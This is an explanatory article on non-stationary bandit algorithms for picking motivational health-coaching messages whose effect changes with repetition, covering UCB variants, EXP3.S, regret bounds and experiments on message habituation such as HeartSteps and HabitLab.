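# Non-stationary bandits for persuasive messages that change in effect with repetition

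## Choosing persuasive messages as a bandit problem

A digital health coach that sends its user one motivational message a day must choose what kind to send, such as one that cites expert advice or one that reminds the user of a promise. It then observes how the user responded to that message, but not how the user would have responded to the others. Statisticians and computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after an old nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces several levers with unknown payouts and can learn about a lever only by pulling it. The standard methods assume that each lever's payout rate stays constant. Persuasive messages often violate this assumption because repetition can weaken a message's effect, a pause can restore it, and people also change for reasons unrelated to the coach. Methods for non-stationary bandits drop the assumption.

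*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a coach of this kind that Google researchers tested in the Fitbit app. Each day it chooses among 12 options, which combine six themes, such as planning or social opportunity, with morning or afternoon delivery. It then picks a message on the chosen theme at random from a stock. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller, four-week study in which some versions of a coach learned to choose among four types of message: prompts to review one's own recent activity, reminders of the benefits of exercise, warnings about the downsides of inactivity, and comparisons with other people.

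In a bandit problem, each option is an arm and the measured response is the reward. Here an arm will usually be a persuasive strategy, meaning a type of message rather than a particular sentence. Lee and colleagues used the change in a user's step count over the 24 hours after the message, relative to that user's pre-study baseline, as the reward. Hofer and colleagues used a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5. They limited the number of arms to four because each additional one would have substantially raised the number of responses the algorithm needed.

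A coach that always sends the message with the best record so far can settle on one too early. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) illustrate this in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* with an example that can be adapted to messages. Suppose the coach has sent messages 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and message 3 only five times, with two successes. Message 2 is almost certainly worse than message 1, so there is no reason to keep trying it. Message 3 has the same observed success rate as message 2, but after only five trials it could still turn out to be the best. Sending message 1 again is exploitation, because the coach uses what it already knows. Trying message 3 is exploration, which is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to use the result.

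The usual yardstick for a method is its regret, the expected reward it loses by not choosing the best arm every time. Write $\mu_j$ for the mean reward of arm $j$, $\mu^*$ for the highest of these means, and $T_j(n)$ for the number of times the method has chosen arm $j$ in $n$ rounds. Then

$$R_n = \sum_j (\mu^* - \mu_j)\,\mathbb{E}[T_j(n)]$$

If the best message succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, a coach that has sent the weaker one 30 times has a regret of 30 × 0.20, or six successes. Some regret is unavoidable because the coach has to try the messages to learn which works best. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild conditions, regret must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

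### UCB1 and Thompson sampling

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1, whose name stands for "upper confidence bound". It tries every arm once and from then on chooses the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average reward of arm $i$ so far (on a scale from 0 to 1), $n_i$ is the number of times the method has chosen it, and $t$ is the number of rounds so far. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. At round 100 it is 0.96 for an arm with ten trials and 0.32 for an arm with ninety. Stationarity enters through the average, which gives a response from the first week the same weight as yesterday's, and through the bonus, which shrinks with every trial as if old responses were as good a guide to the next one as new ones.

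Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's success rate. For yes-or-no responses this is a beta distribution, whose two parameters usually both start at 1, making every success rate equally plausible. Each success adds one to the first parameter, and each failure adds one to the second. In every round the method draws a random success rate from each arm's distribution and chooses the arm with the highest draw. On the record of 600, 400 and two successes above, it would send message 1 with probability 0.82, message 3 with probability 0.18 and message 2 practically never. The method assumes that each success rate is unknown but fixed, so its counts only grow, the distributions narrow, and exploration dies out. This is appropriate if the rates are fixed, but if they drift, a message that did badly in March may never get another trial in June.

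Both methods also need a lot of data. Auer and colleagues proved that in $n$ rounds UCB1 chooses an arm whose mean is $\Delta$ below the best at most $8 \ln n / \Delta^2$ times on average, plus a small constant. For a gap of 0.20 that is about $200 \ln n$, which exceeds $n$ for roughly the first 1,460 rounds, or four years of daily messages. The bound is loose, with a constant at least sixteen times the best possible one, so UCB1 can do much better. Still, a single user supplies few responses, and both Lee and colleagues and Hofer and colleagues pool responses across users. If repetition changes a message's effect, pooling can distort the estimates by mixing people who are seeing a type of message for the first time with people who have seen it ten times.

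### From bandits to Markov decision processes

Most real coaches have some information about the user before they choose a message. A contextual bandit uses this information to predict each arm's reward for that user on that day. The Fitbit coach's inputs include recent step counts, the day of the week and the messages the user received over the past week, so it can in principle predict a lower reward for a theme it has just used. The bandit that Hofer and colleagues ran had three psychological measures as inputs, including self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability to act), but no record of past messages. Both bandits pick the arm with the highest predicted next reward, except when they explore. Neither accounts for how today's message affects the user's receptiveness next week.

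A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the person as being in one of several states, such as motivated or unmotivated. Each choice brings a reward and can move the person to another state, with a transition probability for each possible move. The aim is to maximize the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. A discount factor sets how much less. *Persuading to Prepare for Quitting Smoking with a Virtual Coach* (Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman, 2023) uses a factor of 0.85 for a coach that helps smokers get ready to quit, so a reward five sessions away counts 0.44 times as much as one now. A plain bandit is an MDP with a single state.

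With an MDP, a coach can give up a little reward today to put the person in a better state tomorrow, but it again needs more data. With six strategies and eight states, the coach has to learn 48 average rewards instead of six, plus a set of transition probabilities for each of the 48. The standard MDP also still makes a stationarity assumption. The person can change state, but the rewards and transition probabilities are assumed to be fixed.

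### Outside drift and exposure-driven change

A message can lose its effect through outside drift or exposure-driven change. Outside drift happens regardless of what the coach sends. For example, a prompt to take an evening walk may work well in September and poorly in December because the evenings have become dark and cold. It would have worked poorly in December even if the coach had never sent it before. Exposure-driven change results from the coach's own choices. A reminder of what experts recommend may work well on Monday but have little effect by Friday because the user has read much the same thing every day that week, a decline that different choices would have prevented.

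Researchers call the corresponding problems restless and rested bandits. In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) write the mean reward of arm $i$ in both problems as $\mu_i(t, n)$, where $t$ is the current round and $n$ is the number of times the learner has already chosen the arm. An arm is restless if its mean depends only on $t$, and rested if it depends only on $n$. Their examples are content that goes out of date (restless) and a listener who tires of hearing the same genre of song (rested).

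A coach's best choice of message depends on which kind of change is occurring. Under outside drift, its choices don't affect future rewards, so it should send the strongest message in each round, and the only difficulty is identifying it. Under exposure-driven change, sending a message also changes its future reward. Sending the strongest message is still optimal if messages only wear out and never recover, but if rest can restore them, holding a strong message back for a while may be better.

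Learning is harder when some arms change with time and others change with use. Seznec and colleagues considered one arm of each kind, with rewards between 0 and 1 that can only fall, and at most one drop per arm. They proved that for any learning method, there is a problem of this kind where its average reward per round is about an eighth of a point below that of the best possible sequence of choices, however long it runs. The drifting arm's reward in a given round can only be collected in that round, whereas the other arm keeps its value until the learner uses it. So it can be right to take the drifting arm first even when its reward is lower, but only if the other arm will wear out before the end, which the learner cannot know in advance. This is a worst case, and a coach with some prior knowledge of how fast its messages wear out may do better. But it is a good reason to be wary of any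 method that is claimed to handle every kind of change at once.

The labels "rested" and "restless" are easy to confuse, and writers do not all use them in the same way. Both come from a model in which the arms are projects, each with its own state. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) explains that in the classic version a project's state stays frozen while nobody works on it, and that Peter Whittle dropped this condition in the late 1980s and called the result restless. A rested arm therefore stays the same while it is not in use. In Whittle's model, the way a project changes may depend on whether anyone is working on it, according to the abstract of *On an index policy for restless bandits* (1990). A message that recovers while the coach leaves it alone is therefore restless in Whittle's sense, even though the coach's choices drive the change. *A Last Switch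 Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2021) studies arms whose rewards fall with consecutive use and change again during a break, and describes its model as "neither rested nor restless". The terms "outside drift" and "exposure-driven change" are clearer because they identify the cause of the change.

If a coach sends one type of message more and more often through the autumn and the response to it falls, the season and the repetition can explain the fall equally well. Separating their effects requires data on users who received the message at different rates over the same weeks, preferably because the coach assigned messages at random.

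### A two-message example

A hypothetical example shows how changes in a message's effect with exposure affect an average. Each round, a coach sends one of two messages, A or B, and the response is either a success or a failure.

| Message | Situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A | First send, or after two or more rounds of rest | 0.60 |
| A | After one round of rest | 0.45 |
| A | Straight after another A | 0.20 |
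| B | Always | 0.40 |

Nothing in the table depends on the date, so there is no outside drift. B is an ordinary stationary arm. Its average settles at 0.40 if the coach sends it often enough, regardless of how it chooses messages otherwise.

A's average also settles, but at a value that depends on how often the coach sends A. If the coach sends A every round, the first message has a 0.60 chance of success and all later ones 0.20, so the average tends to 0.20. If the coach sends A every second round, the average tends to 0.45, and if every third round, to 0.60. More data does not help decide which of these is A's true mean, because each is correct for the schedule that produced it.

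Choosing at random does not reveal a true mean either. Suppose the coach flips a fair coin each round. Half of the A messages come straight after another A, a quarter after one round of rest and a quarter after a longer rest. A's average tends to 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.60, which is about 0.36. This makes A look weaker than B, although A is stronger after even one round of rest.

UCB1 and Thompson sampling would each track a single number for A, which would depend on their own recent choices. A high estimate leads them to send A more often, which weakens its effect. If the estimate is low, they stop sending A and its effect recovers, but the estimate doesn't reflect the recovery because they are no longer testing it. The regret formula also fails, because it compares each arm with the highest mean, and A has no defined mean until the schedule is fixed.

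## What repetition does to a message's effect

In the two-message example, A's chance of success drops from 0.60 to 0.20 as soon as the coach repeats it. But in laboratory experiments, people often respond better to the third exposure than to the first, and only later respond worse. The rise is called wear-in and the fall is called habituation. A coaching algorithm has to allow for both, so it matters how many exposures it takes before the response starts to fall and whether a break reverses the fall.

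### Wear-in and habituation in experiments

*Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979) reports two experiments. In one, people heard a persuasive message one, three or five times in succession, or not at all, then rated their agreement with it and listed the arguments they could remember. In the other, which *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?* summarizes, 193 students listened over headphones to a case for more university funding. Some heard that this would not require higher tuition, and others that it would raise tuition by $70 a quarter. The students rated their agreement on a 15-point scale, then had three minutes to write down what they had thought while listening.

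In both experiments, agreement rose and then fell as the number of hearings increased. Among the 193 students, agreement peaked after three hearings. The prospect of higher tuition lowered agreement but did not change this rise and fall.

Better memory cannot explain the rise, because the number of arguments a student recalled barely correlated with agreement. When the students listed their thoughts, those who had heard the message three times gave fewer counterarguments than those who had heard it once, but after five hearings counterarguments rose again. Irrelevant thoughts kept increasing with repetition. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that moderate repetition gives people time to see the merits of an argument. After that, people start to argue back because they get bored or because they feel pressured, a resistance psychologists call reactance when it is a response to pressure.

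These participants heard one recording several times in a single sitting, and the outcome measured was their opinion. A coach sends messages a day or more apart, usually varies the wording, and is meant to change behavior. The peak at three hearings is therefore a poor guide to how many daily messages a person will tolerate.

In advertising research, the peak comes later. In *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments, Susanne Schmidt and Martin Eisend found that attitudes were most favorable at about ten exposures, while recall rose linearly and did not level off before the eighth. According to WARC, a marketing research company, Jennifer Lee Burton and colleagues challenged the convention of planning for three to ten exposures in a later study. They attributed part of the difference between their results and the older ones to the amount of media people now consume.

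The effect of repetition also depends on the audience. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned* describes a 2023 experiment that repeatedly exposed 845 people to messages about climate change. Repetition made the messages more persuasive to people who viewed them favorably and less persuasive to those who didn't. If a coach pools data from both groups, these effects could cancel out, making repetition appear to have no effect.

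Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, translate some of this psychology into a reward function. If a person sees ads at times $t_0, t_1, \dots$, the reward from ad $i$ is

$$R_i = B(i) - \gamma \sum_{j<i} \delta^{\,t_i - t_j}$$

The term $B(i)$ depends only on how many ads the person has seen before. It is concave, so each further exposure adds less than the previous one and may eventually subtract. The sum represents annoyance. Each earlier ad contributes an amount that shrinks with time at a rate set by $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, while $\gamma$ sets the overall strength of the annoyance. Darmasubramanian and colleagues cite estimates of $\delta$ between 0.7 and 0.99. The annoyance from an ad halves in about 2 units of time when $\delta$ is 0.7 and in about 34 when it is 0.98.

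A break reduces the annoyance but doesn't change $B(i)$, because the person has still seen the same number of ads. An algorithm that models both effects must therefore track both the number of past exposures and their timing. With a fixed number of ads, the best timing depends only on the annoyance term. Even spacing is close to optimal when $\delta$ is small, but as $\delta$ grows, the best schedule puts more of the ads at the start and end of the period. Darmasubramanian and colleagues tested their schedules only within the model, with known parameters and interchangeable ads. A coach would have to learn the parameters from each user's responses.

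### Prompts that may gain from repetition

Some prompts may work better the more often a person sees them. The coach that Albers and colleagues built for smokers could cite experts, appeal to a commitment, or ask the user to make a plan of the form "if this situation arises, then I will do this activity". A smoker might plan to write down the day's cigarettes after dinner. Such a plan is supposed to link a cue to an action, so that finishing dinner brings the notebook to mind. Repeating the plan rehearses this link, and the cue can still trigger the action even if the user is bored with the prompt by the tenth time.

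This argument applies only to repetitions of the same plan. If the coach asks for a new plan every day, no link gets much rehearsal. A bandit algorithm that counts how often it has chosen "planning" treats both cases the same.

Albers and colleagues also built some repetition into their other strategies. After each session, users received a reminder with a question based on the strategy the coach had just used, partly because repetition can lead people to think about a message more deeply. Cacioppo and Petty proposed the same mechanism for wear-in.

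*Motivating Adherence to Exercise Plans Through a Personalized Mobile Health App* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2021) provides some field evidence from exercise reminders. The experiment varied whether gym users received emotional messages, logical messages or none, and whether the app repeated them. People who received repeated messages completed more of their plans. Among those classed as "thinking" rather than "feeling" types by a personality questionnaire, repetition raised adherence by 27%. But "repeated" here meant one repetition, which would fall within the wear-in phase of most experiments. The sample was also small. Of the 160 people who downloaded the app, 89 remained active for the two months, or about seven for each of the 12 groups. Participants also reported their own adherence.

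### HeartSteps and HabitLab

Two field experiments followed people through more exposures. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports the first trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. The trial was micro-randomized, meaning that it randomized each participant again at every decision point. Forty-four adults used the app for six weeks. At each of five daily times that the user had picked, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6. Half of the suggestions proposed a walk, and half proposed a way to interrupt sitting. This trial did not use a learning algorithm, though later versions of HeartSteps did.

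Over the whole trial, a suggestion added 35 steps to an average of 253 in the next half hour, an increase of 14% that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The effect was much larger at the start of the study, when a suggestion added 167 steps, or 66%. If it fell in a straight line, an average of 14% would put it at zero after about four weeks. Walking suggestions had a larger effect, adding 271 steps at first and 59 on average, but their effect also fell. The suggestions to interrupt sitting had no detectable effect on steps.

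The trial compared moments with and without a suggestion, so a busy week that reduced walking equally at both cannot explain the decline. But the trial cannot exclude the more encouraging possibility that users learned to take walks without being told to. Their step counts at moments without a suggestion would then have risen, narrowing the gap even though the app had succeeded.

HabitLab is a browser extension for people who want to spend less time on sites such as Facebook and YouTube. It has 27 interventions, including a timer at the top of the page, a ten-second wait before the site opens, and hidden comments. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2018), in *Rotating Online Behavior Change Interventions Increases Effectiveness But Also Increases Attrition*, compared showing the same intervention every time with rotating among them. Their main experiment had 217 new users. For each site, the extension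 picked one intervention at random and showed it on every visit during the user's static days. On rotation days, it picked one at random for each visit. Users alternated between the two conditions in blocks of one to seven days. HabitLab also has a bandit algorithm that looks for the best intervention for each user, but Kovacs and colleagues turned it off to study rotation by itself.

The static interventions wore off quickly. Each previous day of seeing the intervention was associated with 25% more time on the site, from a baseline of 117 seconds a day. This estimate comes from just 124 observations and can only describe the first days, since compounding it for a week would give almost five times the baseline.

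Rotating interventions reduced daily time on a site from an estimated 146 seconds to 96, a drop of 34%. The static intervention was drawn at random from the same set, so the rotated interventions were no better on average. Rotation most likely worked better because it kept users from getting used to any one intervention.

But rotation also drove users away. Among people who started with rotation, 39% still had the extension after seven days, compared with 68% of those who started with a static intervention. Users were most likely to leave just after rotation began. On the day after a switch from static to rotating interventions, 36% of users left, twice the usual daily rate, while a switch from rotating to static did not affect how many left. In a ten-week follow-up, Kovacs and colleagues gave new users either one intervention per site, half of the default set, or the full set. Users with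 the full set were about twice as likely to leave at any given time as users with one. This result comes from the 91 people who had not changed their settings.

Of the users who gave a reason for uninstalling HabitLab, 36% said that the interventions were annoying and 33% that the extension did not feel effective. Kovacs and colleagues then tried telling users, when an intervention appeared, that they might see a different one on each visit. One version also let users turn off the new intervention immediately. These changes cut attrition by more than half, and 80% of new users were still active after a week. So some users had apparently left because they were confused by the changing interventions or wanted more control over them, rather than because they disliked variety.

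If a bandit algorithm's reward is based only on time on site among people still using the extension, rotation looks like a clear success because the users who left are not in the data. A designer can add a penalty for dropout to the reward, but must then decide how large the penalty for each lost user should be.

### Telling habituation apart from other changes

A falling response rate is not in itself evidence of habituation, because the mix of people receiving the message may have changed. Kovacs and colleagues mention a health program whose first email reminder succeeded 28% of the time and whose fifth succeeded only 18%. People may have grown tired of the reminders, but the rate could also fall this way if no one did. Suppose the program stops reminding anyone who responds, and that half of its users respond to any reminder with probability 0.43 and the other half with probability 0.13.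 The first reminder succeeds 28% of the time. By the fifth, about 84% of the people still receiving reminders are from the less responsive half, so it succeeds about 18% of the time, even though no one's probability of responding has changed.

Before the fifth reminder is sent, 89% of the responsive half has responded and left the pool, against 43% of the other half. The people who get the fifth reminder are therefore mostly from the less responsive half, and it succeeds about 18% of the time, even though no one's responsiveness has changed.

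Selective dropout can also hide habituation. If the users most tired of a coaching app delete it, those who remain will look as responsive as before. One remedy is to keep measuring everyone who started, for example with a step counter that keeps recording after a user mutes the messages.

Even without dropout, a decline could come from outside drift. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define effects that separate the two. Their subject is advice from algorithms to people such as doctors, who may come to rely on the advice too much or learn to ignore it, but the definitions also work for messages. They compare three groups on the same day $t$: people who have received the message every day, people who receive it for the first time that day, and people who have never received it. Write $\bar{Y}_t$ for the average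 response in each group. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar{Y}_t^{\text{always}} - \bar{Y}_t^{\text{never}}}_{\text{global effect } G_t} = \underbrace{\bar{Y}_t^{\text{first}} - \bar{Y}_t^{\text{never}}}_{\text{immediate effect } I_t} + \underbrace{\bar{Y}_t^{\text{always}} - \bar{Y}_t^{\text{first}}}_{\text{habituation effect } H_t}$$

On day 1 nobody has any earlier exposure, so $H_1 = 0$ and the change in the global effect is

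$$G_t - G_1 = (I_t - I_1) + H_t$$

The bracketed term is outside drift, because it compares people who are new to the message on different dates. $H_t$ is the change caused by exposure. Wang and Baiocchi call this change habituation whether it is positive or negative, so a positive value corresponds to wear-in. Suppose a message adds 200 steps on day 1. On day 30, it adds 150 steps for people receiving it for the first time and 80 for people who have received it daily. The effect on daily recipients has fallen by 120 steps, of which 50 are due to outside drift and 70 to repetition.

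To estimate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that randomly assigns people to start receiving advice at different times, to stop at different times, to receive it always, or never to receive it. The people who stop show whether past advice still affects behavior after it ends. In a coaching trial, they would show whether users had learned to walk unprompted, a possibility that the HeartSteps comparison does not rule out. This design needs a larger sample, because a trial with six weekly periods needs at least 12 groups and each comparison uses only some of them.

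A fading novelty effect is harder to separate from habituation, since both result from exposure. To account for the novelty of the app, the trial can introduce a new type of message to people who have already used the app for different lengths of time. The novelty of the message itself is part of $H_t$, but it differs from habituation in how it responds to a break. After two weeks without a message, people may have stopped being tired of it, but it is still no longer new to them. Measuring this difference requires a group that receives the message, goes without it, and then receives it again. Wang and Baiocchi's design has no such group, so a coach's designers would have to add one to learn anything about recovery.

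Micro-randomized trials have a different limitation. Wang and Baiocchi show that randomizing every decision separately gives a biased estimate of the global effect if responses steadily rise or fall with the number of past exposures. One of their models keeps a running measure of exposure,

$$S_t = \rho S_{t-1} + (1-\rho) Z_{t-1}$$

where $Z_{t-1}$ is 1 if the person received the advice last time and 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ determines how slowly old exposures fade. Adapted to a message that wears out, the effect of sending it might be $200 - 150\,S_t$ steps. With constant sending, $S_t$ approaches 1 and the effect falls to 50 steps. If the trial sends the message with probability 0.6, as HeartSteps sent its suggestions, $S_t$ averages 0.6 in the long run and the measured effect is 110 steps. That is the correct answer for a coach that goes on sending at the same rate. A coach that used the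 result to justify sending at every opportunity would get less than half as much.

### Repeated exposure to AI persuaders

There is little evidence on whether people tire of an AI persuader. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behavior changes over repeated exposure. Those trials concern advice rather than persuasion, but in either case researchers cannot detect a decline in effect if they don't account for repeated exposure.

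In *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (Hofer, Haag and colleagues, 2026), ninety people recalled five situations from the past week and rated messages about physical activity that GPT-4o had written for them. GPT-4o had the person's personality scores for some messages but not others. This made no detectable difference to the ratings of individual messages. However, people who received a larger share of personality-informed messages rated the messages overall as more personal and appropriate, and reported less negative feeling.

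Hofer, Haag and colleagues suggest that rapport with an AI system may build up over many messages. If so, repeated contact could strengthen its influence. But their participants rated everything in retrospect, in a single session, so the results cannot show whether a message's effect grows or fades over weeks. The shares also differed between people because the model sometimes did not send a message, and the situations in which this happened may have affected the ratings too. It is still unknown whether an AI persuader's effect falls with repeated use.

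### Wording, strategy or sender

A language model can word a message differently every day, but this helps only if people tire of the wording. They might instead tire of the strategy, and find a fifth appeal to expert opinion stale however the coach phrases it. Or they might tire of the sender and stop reading its notifications.

The experiments above do not settle which it is. Cacioppo and Petty repeated a recording, so the wording, argument and speaker stayed the same. HabitLab's rotation changed both the appearance of the interventions and the strategies behind them. The decline in HeartSteps is harder to explain by wording alone, because the app adapted its suggestions to the user's circumstances. However, its users received the same two kinds of suggestion from the same app throughout.

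The right algorithm depends on what people tire of. If they tire of a message's wording, the coach can treat strategies as ordinary arms and draw a fresh message each time, as the Fitbit coach does from its stock. If they tire of strategies, the coach needs to track exposure to each arm separately, and rotating strategies should help. If they tire of the sender, every message weakens the response to all the others, and rotation cannot restore it.

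A trial could test whether users tire of a sentence, a strategy or the coach itself by randomly assigning them to receive the same sentence every day, new sentences with the same strategy every day, new strategies from the same coach every day, or less frequent messages. If the response falls equally fast in all the daily groups but holds up in the group with less frequent messages, users are tiring of the coach. The coach then needs the option of sending nothing, which a bandit that must choose a message every day does not have.

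## Forgetting old data

The simplest way to adapt a standard bandit method to drift from outside causes is to give old responses less weight or drop them. This works less well when repetition causes the change, because even an up-to-date average doesn't show how the response depends on how long it has been since a message was last sent.

### Discounted and sliding-window UCB

Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed discounted UCB in 2006. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analyzed it and their own variant, sliding-window UCB. Like UCB1, both methods choose the arm with the highest sum of average reward and uncertainty bonus, but they calculate these two terms from recent data.

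Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past observation by a forgetting factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, in each round. Most papers call $\gamma$ a discount factor, but it applies to past observations and is unrelated to the factor by which an MDP discounts future rewards. If $I_s$ is the arm chosen in round $s$ and $X_s$ the reward, the weighted number of trials and the weighted mean of arm $i$ are

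$$N_t(i)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-s}\,\mathbf 1\{I_s=i\},\qquad \bar X_t(i)=\frac{1}{N_t(i)}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\gamma^{t-s}X_s\,\mathbf 1\{I_s=i\}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, the method chooses the arm with the highest value of

$$\bar X_t(i)+2\sqrt{\frac{\xi\ln n_t}{N_t(i)}}$$

where $n_t$ is the sum of the weighted counts over all arms and the constant $\xi$ sets how much the method explores. In a long run, $n_t$ approaches $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the method's effective memory. With a factor of 0.95, the memory is 20 observations, shared among all the arms, and a daily response loses half its weight in about two weeks.

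Suppose a message succeeded twice about six weeks ago and failed yesterday and today. Its ordinary average is 0.50. With a factor of 0.95, its weighted mean is 0.11, and the bonus is based on a weighted count of about 2.2 responses instead of four. If the coach stops sending the message, both sums in the weighted mean shrink at the same rate, so the mean stays at 0.11. But the weighted count falls, so the bonus grows and the coach eventually tries the message again.

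Sliding-window UCB gives full weight to the last $\tau$ rounds and ignores older ones. Its bonus is $\sqrt{\xi\ln(\min(t,\tau))/N_t(i)}$, where $N_t(i)$ is now the number of times the method chose arm $i$ within the window. Because the window covers rounds rather than trials of a particular arm, an arm may have no trials left in it. The arm's bonus is then infinite, so the method tries it immediately.

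Garivier and Moulines compared both forgetting methods with UCB1 in a simulation of 10,000 rounds. One arm succeeded with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.3. A third succeeded with probability 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when the probability rose to 0.9. UCB1 detected the rise quickly because it had rarely tried the third arm, so that arm's bonus was still large. But after round 5,000, UCB1 took a very long time to return to the first arm because the third arm's average fell slowly. As a rough calculation, if the third arm has 2,000 trials with an average of 0.9 and then succeeds 40% of the time, its average needs another 8,000 trials to fall to 0.5. Both forgetting methods adapted much sooner and did about equally well.

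### How much to forget

A short memory makes the estimates noisy, and a long one fills them with stale data. To find the best compromise, Garivier and Moulines measured dynamic regret, the reward lost against a benchmark that uses the best arm in every round:

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\max_i\mu_t(i)-\mathbb E[\mu_t(I_t)]\right)$$

Suppose that the mean rewards change abruptly $M$ times in $T$ rounds and stay constant in between. After each change, the window contains some stale data for up to $\tau$ rounds, which can cost up to $M\tau$ wrong choices. Forgetting also forces the method to keep relearning which arms are worse. Each window needs a number of trials proportional to $\ln\tau$ for this, and there are $T/\tau$ windows. Leaving out constants that depend on the gaps between arms, the number of wrong choices is at most about

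$$\frac{T\ln\tau}{\tau}+M\tau$$

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The two terms balance when $\tau$ is proportional to $\sqrt{T\ln T/M}$, which gives regret of order $\sqrt{MT\ln T}$. Discounted UCB achieves regret of order $\sqrt{MT}\,\ln T$. Garivier and Moulines also proved that no method can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt T$ once changes are possible, so both methods are close to optimal for a fixed number of changes.

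UCB1 achieves logarithmic regret in a stationary problem because it tries an inferior arm only about $\ln T$ times in $T$ rounds. If rewards change, that arm could become the best during the long stretches when UCB1 doesn't sample it, and regret can then reach order $T/\ln T$.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the recommended window is $2\sqrt{T\ln T/M}$. For a year of daily messages ($T=365$) with four abrupt changes ($M=4$), that is about 46 days. The recommended forgetting factor is 0.974, which gives a memory of about 38 days. A single user would supply, on average, fewer than four responses per window for each of the Fitbit coach's 12 options. Pooling users helps, but only if their responses change at about the same time.

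### Scheduled restarts and EXP3.S

People's circumstances often change gradually, so counting abrupt changes may be the wrong measure. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the total movement of the means instead. Their variation budget $V$ satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_i|\mu_{t+1}(i)-\mu_t(i)|\le V$$

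One message whose success rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4 uses 0.2 of the budget whether it falls overnight or over three months.

Their method, Rexp3, divides the run into blocks and discards everything it has learned at the end of each. Within a block it runs EXP3, an algorithm that chooses arms at random with probabilities that depend on their past rewards. Every arm starts with a weight $w_i$ of 1. The probability of choosing arm $i$ out of $K$ arms is

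$$p_i=(1-\eta)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}+\frac{\eta}{K}$$

so a share $\eta$ of the choices is uniformly random. After observing reward $X$, the method multiplies the chosen arm's weight by $\exp(\eta X/(Kp_i))$. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how rarely the method observes each arm. A success from an arm with probability 0.1 counts as ten, which makes up for the nine rounds in ten when the method chooses something else.

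EXP3.S forgets old data without restarting. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2022) explains that it updates the weights as EXP3 does, but also adds a small fraction of the total weight to every arm in each round. This keeps a poor arm's weight from becoming negligible, so if the arm improves, it can overtake the leading arm after a fairly short run of good rewards. In plain EXP3, it would first have to make up the whole deficit from its earlier poor rewards. In Garivier and Moulines's simulations, EXP3.S adapted more slowly than the two UCB methods, even with its parameters tuned to the problem.

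Restarts lead to a simple derivation of the best possible regret rate under a variation budget. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, restart MOSS, a refinement of UCB1, every $\tau$ rounds. If the means move by a total of $v$ within a block, acting on stale data costs at most $3v$ per round, or $3\tau v$ for the block. Over all blocks this adds up to at most $3\tau V$. Each block also starts without data, and learning which arm is best costs up to $49\sqrt{K\tau}$. With about $T/\tau$ blocks, the total is roughly

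$$3\tau V+49\,T\sqrt{\frac{K}{\tau}}$$

The two terms grow at the same rate when $\tau=K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, and the regret is then of order $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

Besbes and colleagues proved that no method can achieve a better rate. In their worst case, one arm, drawn afresh at random for each block of $\tau$ rounds, has a mean of $1/2+\varepsilon$, and all others have a mean of $1/2$. If $\varepsilon$ is about $1/\sqrt\tau$, a block is too short to identify the better arm reliably. Ignoring the number of arms, any method then loses about $\sqrt\tau$ per block, or $T/\sqrt\tau$ overall. These changes stay within the budget only if $\varepsilon T/\tau$ is at most $V$, so the shortest possible block has about $(T/V)^{2/3}$ rounds. With blocks of that length, the total loss is again about $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

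The regret per round is therefore of order $(KV/T)^{1/3}$, so halving it requires cutting the variation per round to one-eighth. For four messages over a year with a variation budget of 2, the formula gives a restart every 52 days. With Wei and Srivastava's constants, the regret bound exceeds 5,000 successes, but no method can lose more than 365 in a year of daily messages. The rates are useful for comparing methods and setting block lengths, but they don't provide a useful guarantee for one user over one year.

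Besbes and colleagues also simulated two arms whose success rates rose and fell in opposite directions. With the budget $V$ fixed at 3, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. With $V=3\sqrt T$, the measured exponent was 0.92, above the predicted 0.83. With $V=3T^{0.9}$, it was 1.00, so the average loss per round no longer fell as runs got longer.

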